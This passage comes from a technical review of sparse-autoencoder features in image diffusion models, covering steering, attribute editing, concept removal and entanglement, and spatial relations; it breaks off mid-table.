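For down.2.1, the researchers compared what activates a feature with what it produces. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature from its activating images, and the researchers then generated pictures from an empty prompt with only that feature active in the block. These pictures had an average CLIP similarity to the caption of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the feature's top images and 0.12 for random images. The features in this block therefore mostly produce what they respond to.

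The SAEs also explained most of the variation in two settings they weren't trained on, four-step SDXL Turbo and the original many-step SDXL, and their features could steer both. For most of the generation, each step's code was very similar to the previous step's. But small changes can add up, and Lei and Yao found that the features most closely tied to a concept changed considerably over 50 steps of SDXL.

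Steering SDXL from the first denoising step changed the image a lot, and starting later preserved more of the original. Features from up.0.1 began to have an effect at later steps than those from down.2.1, which is consistent with SDXL forming layout before texture.

### Nine kinds of edit, none of them a relation

*One-Step is Enough* introduces a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure these effects. Each test uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The generator makes both pictures from the same noise, and a segmentation program outlines the bunny and the pig. The generator then makes the bunny picture again, with the strongest pig features added and the strongest bunny features subtracted.

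They rank features by how much larger a share of the code each one has in the pig picture than in the bunny picture:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{\bar f_i^{\,\text{pig}}}{\sum_j \bar f_j^{\,\text{pig}}}-\frac{\bar f_i^{\,\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j \bar f_j^{\,\text{bunny}}}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average activation inside the outline. The benchmark has 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style.

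For the same amount of overall change, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than individual neurons did in every category except deleting an object. The deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. With the same exception, SAE features also did better than a simpler method that transfers the whole difference in activations, though that method was also highly effective. Yeung and colleagues found that a similar method without an SAE did about as well as their SAE.

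None of the benchmark's categories involves a relation between objects. Pose comes closest, but its example, in which a dog goes from lying down to jumping up, changes only one object. In the example that adds flowers to a woman's hair, the outline of the flowers in the other picture determines where they go.

The ranking formula would also work poorly for a role swap, because it averages over positions and so discards the layout. The benchmark rarely selected features from the composition block, perhaps because the two pictures in a pair start from the same noise and have similar prompts, so their layouts tend to be similar.

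Some of the captions suggest relations. The paper lists GPT-4o's captions for the first ten and last ten features of the composition block. The numbering is arbitrary, so these 20 are in effect a random sample. The caption for feature 5115 is "Handling or manipulating various objects", and two of its images came from prompts about a woman holding up a photo and a man holding up a tennis ball. Feature 5110 has a caption about containment. If two features in 20 concern relations, the full dictionary of 5,120 could contain hundreds of such features.

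A caption is weak evidence of what a feature represents, however. Feature 5110 might respond to boxes and folders, and feature 5115 to raised hands. The researchers show pictures with feature 5115 strengthened and weakened, but they didn't measure whether the people in them picked things up or put them down. Even a real feature for holding would not need to represent who holds what, because in a picture of a person and a tennis ball, only the person could be holding the other.

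The researchers also suggest that some features in mid.0 may represent how objects relate to each other, but they didn't test this, and steering in that block had little effect. The network does have the location information such features would need. Linear probes predicted a position's row and column from the input to each of the four blocks with 96 to 99% accuracy.

### Searching for a feature by description

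A user who wants a red dress in an image has to find the right feature among thousands. RIEBench finds features by comparing two pictures, so the generator must first make the desired picture. *CASL* ties features to named concepts but needs labelled examples of each concept. Xu and colleagues instead search the feature dictionary with a written description, without labels or a target picture.

Researchers built a visual index for each of 30 dictionaries from two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Each dictionary had 18,432 features. For every feature, they took the 64 of 10,000 generated images that activated it most and cut out a small patch around the most active position in each. They turned the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, gives similar vectors to matching images and texts. They represented the feature by a weighted average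 of its 64 vectors.

Direct retrieval converts "red dress" into a SigLIP 2 vector $t$ and picks the feature whose average patch is most similar to it. This can select a feature for dresses in general. Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference description first:

$$r=t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})$$

As a simplified example, suppose that one axis represents "dress", another represents "red", and "red dress" is at (0.8, 0.6). A dress feature at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a red feature at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so direct retrieval returns the dress feature. Subtracting the reference "dress", at (1, 0), leaves (−0.2, 0.6), and the red feature then scores higher. If the original prompt asks for a green dress, the reference is "green dress" instead.

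The index leaves out features active in fewer than 64 pictures because they had too few examples, so the search can't find them. Across the 30 dictionaries, 41% of features were included, but the number ranged from 373 to 18,298 per dictionary. Reconstruction scores don't reveal when a dictionary has few searchable features. One SAE trained on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features.

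The three dictionaries with the smallest indexes were the worst for steering. Subtracting the average activation before training enlarged the indexes of L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4 and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK dictionaries all had more than 10,000 indexed features already, and a larger index did not consistently improve their steering.

### How much one feature can do

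Xu and colleagues tested steering on 1,000 cases, pairing each of 100 target descriptions with ten contexts. The targets are divided equally among five kinds of attribute: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as straight or curly hair), and local state or geometry (such as a closed or open umbrella). Half the contexts use prompts that leave the attribute unspecified, and the rest use prompts that specify a different one, such as a closed bud when the target is a rose in full bloom.

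A segmentation program outlined the object in the original picture, and the researchers added the chosen feature's direction inside that outline at every denoising step. They tried ten strengths for each case. They measured the wanted change by the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target description and a crop around the object, and the unwanted change by LPIPS outside the outline.

For comparison, the researchers also built a dense direction for each case. They generated a second picture from the target prompt and took the difference between the object's average activations in the two pictures. This method uses information about the answer that retrieval doesn't use. The table shows the wanted change, multiplied by 1,000. The researchers steered SANA, the many-step model from which SANA-Sprint was made, with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

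| Generator | Dense direction | Direct retrieval, average | Contrastive retrieval, average | Contrastive retrieval, best dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 (86% of dense) |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 (78%) |
| SANA | 34.8 | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 (86%) |

Contrastive retrieval did better than direct retrieval with every dictionary on every generator. A single direction found by text search can therefore produce much of the effect of a full activation difference. As with SDXL Turbo, features learned from a one-step model also worked in the related many-step model.

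The researchers chose the best of the ten strengths for each case after seeing the scores. This raises the average even for a useless direction, because at least one of ten small random changes will usually increase the score. The dense direction had the same advantage, so the percentages are more reliable than the gains. The comparison did not include a randomly chosen feature, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from choosing the strength.

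The scoring is also partly circular because SigLIP 2 retrieves the feature, selects the strength and scores the result. If it wrongly matches a pinkish texture to "red dress", it could retrieve a feature for that texture and then give the resulting picture a high score. Scoring by a different model or human judges would be a more independent check.

Better targeting did not reliably reduce changes to the rest of the image. Compared with direct retrieval, contrastive retrieval reduced the change outside the object for 8 of 15 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint and 14 of 15 on Nitro-1-PixArt, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. On SANA-Sprint, the dictionary with the largest gain changed the surroundings more than the dense direction did (0.166 against 0.147). Generating from the target prompt changed them much more (0.393).

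Steering with a well-chosen feature can still have side effects. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because a feature's patches show only what activates it, while its effect on the surroundings depends on what its direction does in later layers. Attention also lets information from the steered positions reach the rest of the picture.

None of the five kinds of target is a relation between objects. The researchers also choose which object gets an attribute by outlining it. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" retrieves a feature for red, and the dress turns red because they applied the feature there. The same feature could turn a nearby cup red if they outlined the cup instead.

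### Steering the prompt's vectors

The text encoder is another place to steer, and one SAE can serve every generator that uses the same encoder. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained SAEs on activations from late layers of CLIP's text encoder. To steer, they encode a second prompt $C$ that describes the concept, such as "a blue car", and add the decoded result to the activations $x$ of the original prompt:

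$$x'=x+\lambda\,W_{\text{dec}}f(C)$$

This adds the whole code of the second prompt, with up to 64 active features per token. The product $W_{\text{dec}}f(C)$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the second prompt's activations without the constant offset. If the reconstruction is good, the method comes close to adding the second prompt's activations directly. The SAE contributes by leaving out whatever its few active features don't capture.

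In example pictures from SDXL-Turbo, the method turned a car blue, changed a close-up of a dog into a full-body view and made a scene wintry. Kim and Ghadiyaram measured steering only for the removal of unsafe content, which uses a negative strength. They note that high strengths can alter an object's identity, and in one picture the style of a bench changed along with the season.

The formula adds the two prompts' vectors in token order, without matching tokens by meaning. With the prompt "a cup beside a car", nothing in the formula directs "blue" to the car. The generator might still apply "blue" to the car because the second prompt contains the word "car", but the paper does not measure this.

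Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, let the user choose which token to change. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of T5, the text encoder that FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 share. To find a direction for laughing, they compare the codes of "a woman" and "a woman laughing". They take each feature's maximum over the tokens of a prompt and keep the features for which this ratio is highest:

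$$R_i=\frac{\max_{\text{tokens}} f_i(\text{a woman laughing})}{\max_{\text{tokens}} f_i(\text{a woman})+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. One pair of prompts gave only a weak edit, so the researchers had GPT-5 write 100 pairs for each edit and extracted the main direction common to the results. The final edit can therefore combine several features.

They add this direction $d$ to the code of one token $e$, with strength $\omega$, and decode the result. Because the decoder is linear, this is the same as

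$$e'=\hat e+\omega\,W_{\text{dec}}\,d$$

where $\hat e$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the token's vector. The edit adds the same vector to whichever token the user picks. Its strength starts low and rises during generation, so that the layout can settle first. In an example of making a woman look angry, a constant strength also altered her hair colour and necklace, and the gradual increase prevented this.

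The researchers tested 432 edits on 63 pictures generated from prompts that included a person. According to their automatic scores, the method balanced making the edit and preserving the picture better than competing methods did. In a study with 390 pairwise comparisons, people preferred its results overall 70 to 93% of the time, depending on the competing method. One competing method was a version of Concept Sliders that the researchers had trained on FLUX.1.

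### Two people in one prompt

Choosing a token helps with attribute binding because each object named in the prompt usually has its own token. With the prompt "a woman beside a kid", a user can add the same laughing direction to "woman" or to "kid", and the choice determines who laughs. A single list of concepts for the whole prompt, like the one El Harzli and colleagues used, cannot make this distinction.

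Because of attention, an edit to the token for one person can mainly affect that person in the image. Suppose the token "woman" has an attention weight of 0.8 at positions on the woman's face and 0.1 at positions on the kid's face. If the edit changes that token's value vector by $\delta$, the attention output changes by $0.8\delta$ on the woman's face and $0.1\delta$ on the kid's. The edit doesn't need an outline of the woman, so it can work before anyone knows where she will appear.

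The separation depends on how well the generator already distinguishes the two people. If the generator gave "woman" the same weight in both faces, both would laugh. In FLUX.1 the text tokens also exchange information inside the generator, so some of the laughter could pass from "woman" to "kid". Choosing a token does not help when one token names several objects. For example, a user cannot make just one of "two cups" red by editing "cups".

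The evidence that editing one person's token changes only that person comes from example pictures. Kamenetsky and colleagues show laughter added to either the woman or the kid, and a picture of two people in which only one gets older. They did not measure how often the edit affected the right person. A suitable test would be to take many prompts with two people, edit each person's token in turn from the same starting noise, and count how often each face changed.

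Binding an attribute to an object this way also doesn't require a feature that represents the binding, because the user chooses which token gets the attribute. An action such as chasing would need a role for each participant, perhaps "chasing" on the monkey's token and "being chased" on the pig's. The SAE might have directions for these roles, but the paper covers attributes such as expressions, age, hair and accessories, and a few edits to the shape or seasonal look of objects.

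### Which attributes can change alone

Colour and texture are the easiest attributes to change with one feature. In tests by Xu and colleagues, edits to these attributes gave comparatively large gains, while local state and geometry were harder to change. The SDXL Turbo results fit this pattern, because colour and material edits mostly used features from a late block, which act locally. Changing an object's colour can also leave its outline intact, whereas changing its pose or shape may require the generator to redraw its surroundings.

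The test itself may add to the difficulty. The researchers steer only the area inside the object's outline in the original picture. When the prompt is for a closed umbrella, that area is narrow, so the generator can open the umbrella only by extending it into positions that receive no steering. Any change there counts as damage to the surroundings.

Stronger steering does not always bring an attribute closer to the target. In one red-dress example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the match. Kamenetsky and colleagues could smoothly vary the intensity of a smile or the age of a face, but adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green also made it look cartoonish. They suspect that the SAE cannot separate concepts that the generator has linked, such as beards and men.

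These edits mostly involve clear contrasts, such as green to red or wood to metal. They don't show whether a feature can turn scarlet into crimson or a husky into a malamute. Testing this would also require a score that can distinguish such similar pairs, and scores from a general model like CLIP or SigLIP 2 might not be precise enough.

The umbrella problem would be more severe when steering a relation. To move a cup from the left of a book to the right, the generator has to erase the cup in one place and draw it in another. An outline around the cup would cover only the place it should leave, and an outline around the new place would give the generator the cup's new position. A fair test would have to add the direction everywhere, or to the words "left of" in the prompt, and leave the cup's position to the generator.

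## Removing one concept without harming others

Steering experiments usually change one picture at a time. Removing a concept is a stricter test of whether a feature isolates it, because the generator should stop drawing that concept for every prompt and still draw everything else. If a feature represents only dogs, suppressing it should leave cats, cartoon style and empty landscapes unchanged. Researchers call unwanted changes to other concepts collateral damage.

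Prompts close to the removed concept are the most informative test of harm to other concepts. A generator that can no longer draw dogs will probably still draw waterfalls, but it may have trouble with wolves. Removing a combination without harm is harder still, because a generator that loses "dogs in cartoon style" should still draw dogs in other styles and other things in cartoon style.

Removing one concept can harm others if the SAE uses one feature for several concepts, or if the edit is so strong that it ruins the image. It can also harm them if the diffusion model represents two concepts so similarly that no dictionary of features can separate them.

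### Suppressing a few features

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) removed styles and objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by suppressing a few SAE features. They used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. It includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw all of them, and classifiers that recognise them. The test prompts follow a fixed pattern, such as "An image of Dogs in Cartoon style."

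To train the SAEs, they wrote 80 short prompts for each object and used each prompt once without a style and once with each of the 50 styles, for a total of 81,600 prompts. They recorded activations at all 50 denoising steps from two attention blocks in the upsampling half of the U-Net. One block worked best for removing objects and the other for removing styles, so they trained one SAE on each block, using activations from all the steps.

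To find the features for a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja score each feature as in RIEBench, by taking its share of the code in pictures with the concept minus its share in pictures without it. They calculate the score separately for each denoising step, so the selected features can change during generation. Most features score close to zero. An average of 1.9 features per object was enough for a simple classifier to recognise the objects at most steps.

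During generation, the method changes a selected feature wherever its activation $f_i$ is above the feature's overall average at that step:

$$f_i\;\rightarrow\;\gamma\,\mu_i(t,c)\,f_i\qquad\text{with }\gamma<0$$

Here $\mu_i(t,c)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ at step $t$ in pictures with the concept. If that average is 2 and $\gamma$ is −1, an activation of 3 becomes −6. The method therefore pushes the activation in the opposite direction rather than just leaving the concept out, which also harms any other concept that shares the feature's direction. It leaves the rest of the code unchanged and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

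The table shows the results in percent. Removal is the share of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognises the target. The other columns show how often it still recognises what should remain.

| Target | Removal | Others of the same kind | The other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 96.8 | 98.7 (other styles) | 98.1 (objects) |
| Objects | 84.2 | 90.1 (other objects) | 76.8 (styles) |

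For styles, this was the best average among ten methods. For objects it came second, with 83.7% against 94.3% for SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights of the generator. Removing an object also damaged the picture's style about a quarter of the time.

Maps of the selected features looked well separated. The features for a brick-like style were active on the brick pattern but not on the object, while those for butterflies were active on butterflies in any style. But a map shows only where a feature responds. The removal score also counts a picture as a success if it is too damaged for anyone to recognise a dog in it. People can sometimes recover concepts that such methods have removed, so a high score doesn't mean the generator has lost the concept.

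### Deciding when to intervene

Another way to limit the damage is to leave most prompts alone. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, trained an SAE on the token vectors inside the text encoder, where others have also steered generators. For a target such as a celebrity's name, they take each feature's highest activation over the tokens of the name and keep the strongest features. They do the same for a list of concepts that the generator should still draw, and then cross out every feature that appears in both:

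$$F_{\text{erase}}=F_{\text{target}}\setminus\bigcup_r F_r$$

Suppose the target's strongest features are 12, 40 and 77, and a concept on the list to keep uses 40 and 81. Feature 40 is shared, so only 12 and 77 can be removed. This avoids harming listed concepts by removing features they share with the target, such as the human body features that "nudity" shares with "person". It doesn't protect concepts missing from the list, and if the target shares all its features with listed concepts, there are none left to suppress.

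Even with no feature suppressed, the SAE's imperfect reconstruction changes the prompt's vectors. Tian and colleagues therefore use the size of the reconstruction error as a classifier. If the error is below a threshold, they treat the prompt as containing a target and pass on the edited vectors. Otherwise, they pass on the original vectors. They call the classifier "zero-shot" because it isn't trained on labelled examples. With 50 celebrities as targets, the errors were clearly separate from those for 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and a large set of ordinary captions.

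This could make removal much safer in practice, but it is little evidence that the features isolate concepts. When a prompt bypasses the SAE, its image is unaffected even if the features mix many concepts together. The classifier also doesn't use information about which features are active. It works only if the SAE reconstructs the targets better than everything else, which depends on what the SAE has learned to reconstruct.

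### Training features to stay apart

Ordinary SAE training doesn't discourage features that help with several concepts, and sparsity can even favour merging concepts into one feature. A feature for fur might help reconstruct both dogs and cats, so suppressing it to remove dogs would also harm the model's images of cats.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, tried to prevent this sharing with a method called SAEParate. It adds concept labels and a contrastive loss, which rewards similar codes for the same concept and different codes for different concepts. For each training example, the method averages the feature scores over all positions, giving more weight to positions that attend strongly to the concept's words. It then scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector $u_i$. The loss is

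$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\frac1{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples in the batch, $P(i)$ contains the other examples with the same label as $i$, and $\tau$ is set to 0.07. Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.9 to another dog picture and also 0.9 to a cat picture. With only these three pictures, the fraction for the dog picture is one half and its contribution to the loss is 0.69. If the similarity to the cat falls to 0.7, the contribution falls to 0.06. Training can achieve this by giving dogs and cats different features.

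SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder, because a single linear step may not be flexible enough to separate similar concepts. In a test with an eighth of the training prompts, an ordinary SAE removed objects in 58% of pictures. Adding only the contrastive loss raised this to 84%, adding only the hidden layer lowered it to 48%, and adding both raised it to 96%. The separation made the SAE somewhat less accurate, increasing the unexplained variance from 17% to 22%.

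With all the prompts, SAEParate removed objects in 95.2% of pictures, while the classifier still recognised 95.9% of other objects and 94.3% of styles. Kim and colleagues list 78.8%, 95.5% and 95.6% for SAeUron on the same measures. SAeUron removed less and did less damage here than in its original results, so the comparison depends on which version and settings one uses. Training SAeUron for as long as SAEParate did not improve it.

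The difference was larger when they removed five objects in turn (buildings, bears, birds, butterflies and cats). SAeUron's average retention fell from 98% after the first removal to 5% after the fifth, so the generator could draw almost nothing correctly. SAEParate's fell only from 97% to 88%, though by then it removed butterflies from just 67% of pictures and cats from 73%. Cywiński and Deja had removed six styles in a row with little damage, which suggests that objects share more features with one another than styles do.

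Kim and colleagues also tested this approach on similar concepts, by removing golden retrievers while trying to keep 13 other dog breeds. The training labels marked each picture only as the breed to remove or as part of the group to keep. SAEParate removed retrievers in every test picture, and the classifier still recognised 77% of the other breeds. SAeUron removed retrievers in 75% of pictures and kept only 33% of the other breeds. The generator's activations therefore contain enough information to separate the breeds fairly well, but an SAE may need labels to turn that information into usable features.

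A preliminary test on a diffusion transformer was less successful. In a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, SAEParate removed objects in 72% of pictures, compared with 43% for SAeUron, but it kept 60% of other objects, compared with SAeUron's 71%. The researchers edited only the image stream, and the text stream may have carried the concept back into it. The figures come from classifiers made for UnlearnCanvas pictures, so their absolute values are uncertain.

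### Pairs of style and object

UnlearnCanvas also includes a test that comes closer to measuring composition. The generator should unlearn a combination of object and style, such as "dogs in cartoon style", but still be able to produce "dogs in ink art style" and "flowers in cartoon style". The table gives averages over 50 combinations, in percent. SAEmnesia is an SAE that assigns each labelled concept to one feature, and in this test each combination had its own feature.

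| Method | Pair removed | Same style, other object kept | Same object, other style kept | Unrelated pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

SAEParate does much better than the other methods on all four measures. The way it works suggests a simpler explanation for these results than features that capture how an object and a style combine.

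Suppose an SAE represents "dogs in cartoon style" with a dog feature and a cartoon feature that are also active for other dogs and other cartoons. Suppressing the dog feature harms dogs in ink art style, and suppressing the cartoon feature harms flowers in cartoon style. Removing only cartoon dogs would require a rule that acts when both features are active. SAEParate instead checks and suppresses each selected feature separately, so to spare other dogs and cartoons, it needs features that are active mainly for cartoon dogs.

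This SAE's training encourages features specific to one pair of object and style. Each label names both, so examples that match only the object or only the style count as different concepts, and the loss gives them four times the usual weight. Training therefore pushes the representations of cartoon dogs and ink art dogs apart, although a compositional code would give them a dog feature in common. At least a fifth of every batch comes from the 50 pairs that the researchers later remove. Kim and colleagues also found that different pairs shared far fewer selected features in this SAE than in SAeUron's.

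SAEParate thus appears to learn a small set of features for each pair of object and style. It uses between 2 and 13 features per pair, and 3.3 on average. At that rate, all 1,000 pairs would take about 3,300 of the SAE's 20,480 features. Adding a third attribute with ten values would make 10,000 combinations and require about 33,000 features, more than the SAE has.

SAeUron's poor result on pairs is also ambiguous. If its features represent cartoon style separately from dogs, suppressing the style feature to remove cartoon dogs would also damage cartoon flowers. The low score of 17% would then reflect a compositional code that the removal rule cannot use. Such a code can't fully explain the result, though, because SAeUron also lost more than a quarter of unrelated pairs.

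A better test of composition would leave some pairs of concepts out of training, then try to remove them using what the SAE had learned about each concept. The closest experiment withheld 25 of the 50 styles from training and removed one style at a time. SAEParate removed unseen styles in 73% of pictures and styles it had seen in 97%, while SAeUron removed unseen styles in 51%. This is some evidence of generalisation to new styles, but not to new combinations.

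The pairs are also simpler than attribute binding between two objects. Each prompt has one kind of object, and the style covers the whole picture, so the generator doesn't need to match styles to objects, as it would for a cartoon dog beside an ink art cat. Spatial relations would be even harder for this method because its loss compares averages over positions, which lose most of the layout.

### Finding a concept and replacing it

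A feature can detect a concept well and still be a poor tool for removing it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, using four kinds of SAE: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, the SDXL Turbo SAE from *One-Step is Enough*, and G-SAE, a method from language models that uses labels to guide features.

They first compared activations before and after suppression. At each method's median strength, between 19% and 84% of the changed values lay outside the range the generator normally produces. This damaged the pictures. A vision-language model found artefacts, such as large grey or white patches, in 43 to 61% of them, compared with 1 to 2% when nothing was removed. Weaker suppression left fewer artefacts but often failed to remove the object.

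The alternative method uses the features only to find the object. It marks every position where any selected feature is above its average, along with neighboring positions. It then replaces the activation at each marked position with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same picture. For a dog on grass, this copies activations from the grass to where the dog would be. The copied activations come from the generator itself, so none has an abnormal value, and nobody has to choose a strength.

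The table compares the two ways of removing objects, with scores in percent. SDXL Turbo has no style score because nobody had fine-tuned it on the benchmark's styles.

| SAE and edit | Removal | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, suppression | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia, suppression | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
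| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE, suppression | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE, replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo, suppression | 13.9 | 85.6 | – | 61.0 |
| SDXL Turbo, replacement | 14.4 | 86.1 | – | 8.0 |

For the first two SAEs, replacement removed slightly fewer objects but preserved the style much better, so some of SAeUron's damage to styles comes from the edit rather than from poor isolation. With G-SAE, replacement also removed far more objects. The low artefact rate on SDXL Turbo is less encouraging than it looks, because the object remained in about 86% of pictures. Results also varied by object. With SAeUron's features, replacement reduced the share of pictures with artefacts from 98% to 4% for birds, but only from 57% to 53% for dogs.

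The difference between the two methods was even larger in human ratings than in the vision-language model's. In a sample of 150 pictures, most of the 18 annotators found artefacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's pictures and in 10% of those made with replacement. The model's figures for the same sample were 40% and 14%. In a second study, people preferred replacement in 885 of 927 comparisons with a clear preference. Another 256 comparisons were ties, and in 231 of these people rated both pictures as bad.

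These results are evidence that the features locate objects well. They are weaker evidence that the decoder directions are wrong, because suppression multiplies a feature by a large negative number, and even an accurate direction could ruin a picture at that strength. But accurate detection doesn't guarantee a good direction for editing, since an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights. The activation at a dog's position also contains information about fur, shadow and outline, which may remain after the "dog" direction is removed.

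Detection was also incomplete. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the positions where SAeUron's features were active, without their neighbours, removal fell from 85% to 49%, apparently because the generator could rebuild the object from information in the surrounding positions. Replacing fewer positions preserved the style in 98% of pictures instead of 87%.

Replacement works for objects because they occupy part of the picture. It discards everything at a position, so it could remove a red apple but not the red alone. A style usually covers the whole picture, leaving no position without the style to copy from. A relation such as "left of" has no area of its own to replace. In a picture of a cup left of a book, replacing either object would remove that object along with the relation.

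### Concepts that the generator represents alike

Better features and gentler edits may not be enough to remove one concept without harming another if the generator uses similar activations for both. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) call this overlap concept entanglement and measure it in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The entanglement score is the share of a target concept's activations that lie close to at least one activation from a neighbouring concept. Two activations count as close if they are no farther apart than two activations of the target typically are. The activations come from 50 prompts per concept, which differ between concepts only in the concept's name. Each activation is the cross-attention output in the middle block at step 25 of 50, averaged over all positions. The neighbours were chosen from ten plausible candidates per target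 by keeping those whose average activations were similar to the target's. For horse, they include donkey, foal and mare. Castle scored 0.27 and dog 0.89.

The researchers also derived a lower limit on the damage:

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the true overlap, which the score estimates, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target. The average change in the activations of other concepts is at most $\gamma$, and $L$ limits how quickly the picture's content can change as activations change. With complete removal, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\gamma$ must be at least $\kappa/L$, so any overlap makes some damage to other concepts unavoidable.

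The proof of this conclusion relies on the strong assumption that the edit moves every activation in the overlapping region, including those from prompts for neighbouring concepts. But a method that reads the prompt first, like the one by Tian and colleagues, could change the activations for "horse" and leave those for "donkey" alone. Averaging over positions may also exaggerate the overlap, since two animals with similar average activations can still differ at individual positions or in other layers.

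Wang and colleagues tested 13 removal methods. UCE and RECE calculate new weights directly. ESD, SalUn, EDiff, CPE, TRUST, AdvUnlearn and STEREO fine-tune the generator, and SEOT, SLD, SAFREE and SAeUron intervene while it runs. The researchers measured damage by prompting for neighbouring concepts and comparing how often a CLIP-based classifier recognised them with the rate for the original generator. STEREO, one of the most aggressive methods, showed the clearest trend.

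| Concept removed with STEREO | Entanglement score | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% |

A perfect order like this would happen by chance once in 120 times. But castle is the only concept with a low score and the only one that isn't an animal. STEREO destroyed two thirds of castle's neighbours despite that low score, so overlap can't explain all of the damage. Five other concepts, including snake, tree and car, showed the same trend much more weakly. Averaged over four fine-tuning methods, the share of neighbours that survived fell from 65% to 59% as the score rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

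On average, no method achieved more than 90% removal while keeping more than 80% of neighbours. TRUST came close, with 94% removal and 76% of neighbours kept. The golden retriever test used a different measure, but SAEParate's result of 100% removal and 77% of neighbours kept would also fall short on neighbours.

SAeUron was the only SAE method among the 13, and the evidence on it is limited. It removed the target in 78% of pictures and kept 59% of neighbours, though the second figure had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across concepts. The researchers suppressed one feature per concept by setting it to zero, which is milder than SAeUron's usual negative multiplier. They tested it on only four animals because the available SAE had no features for castle. The rise in damage from castle to dog has therefore been shown only for fine-tuning methods, not for SAE features. The paper's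 summary says that sparse methods preserve neighbours, which fits poorly with SAeUron's 59%.

A concept's entanglement score also depends on the model and the step at which it is measured. Castle scores 0.27 at step 25, 0.77 at step 10, and 0.72 in SDXL. The ranking of concepts is more stable. In FLUX.1, the researchers could not measure the overlap reliably, but removing dogs, cats or castles with ESD preserved only 36 to 41% of neighbouring concepts, compared with at least 95% of unrelated ones. The vectors from FLUX.1's T5 text encoder showed no measurable overlap for the five main concepts, so the entanglement may arise inside the generator.

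Dogs and castles differ in many ways besides their overlap, so comparing them can't show that entanglement causes the damage. A controlled study of language models gives more direct evidence, though from a different kind of network. Under two of the three removal methods tested, less entangled models lost about a quarter as much as more entangled ones.

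## Spatial relations in generators trained from scratch

It is hard to tell where a large generator represents a relation, because nobody controls its training data. Some researchers therefore train small generators on pictures they design, so that they know every relation in the data and can change one part of the model at a time. They look for the mechanism behind a relation directly, without using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and their results indicate what an SAE would have to find.

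### Two shapes and eight relations

For *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang and colleagues made 10,000 pictures of two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions follow the pattern "red square is above blue circle" and use eight relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals. The wording varies (for example, "higher than" instead of "above"), and each colour word is missing from half the captions.

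The generators are diffusion transformers like PixArt, in which the prompt affects the image only through cross-attention. They come in four sizes, from 3 layers with 3 attention heads each to 12 layers with 12 heads each.

The researchers compared three ways of turning the prompt into vectors. The first is T5. The second, random token embeddings, gives every token $w$ a fixed random vector $e_w$, which contains nothing about the word's meaning or its neighbours, and adds a code for the token's place $t$ in the prompt:

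$$v_t=e_{w_t}+\tfrac16\,\text{pos}(t)$$

The third uses the random vectors without the position code. An appendix adds CLIP.

The researchers followed training with 96 test prompts and later used 264 prompts with 50 pictures each. A program found the shapes and measured their positions. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for the largest generators. The prompts in the last column have an extra "the" before the second object.

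| Text vectors | Colours | Shapes | Binding | Relation | Relation with "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
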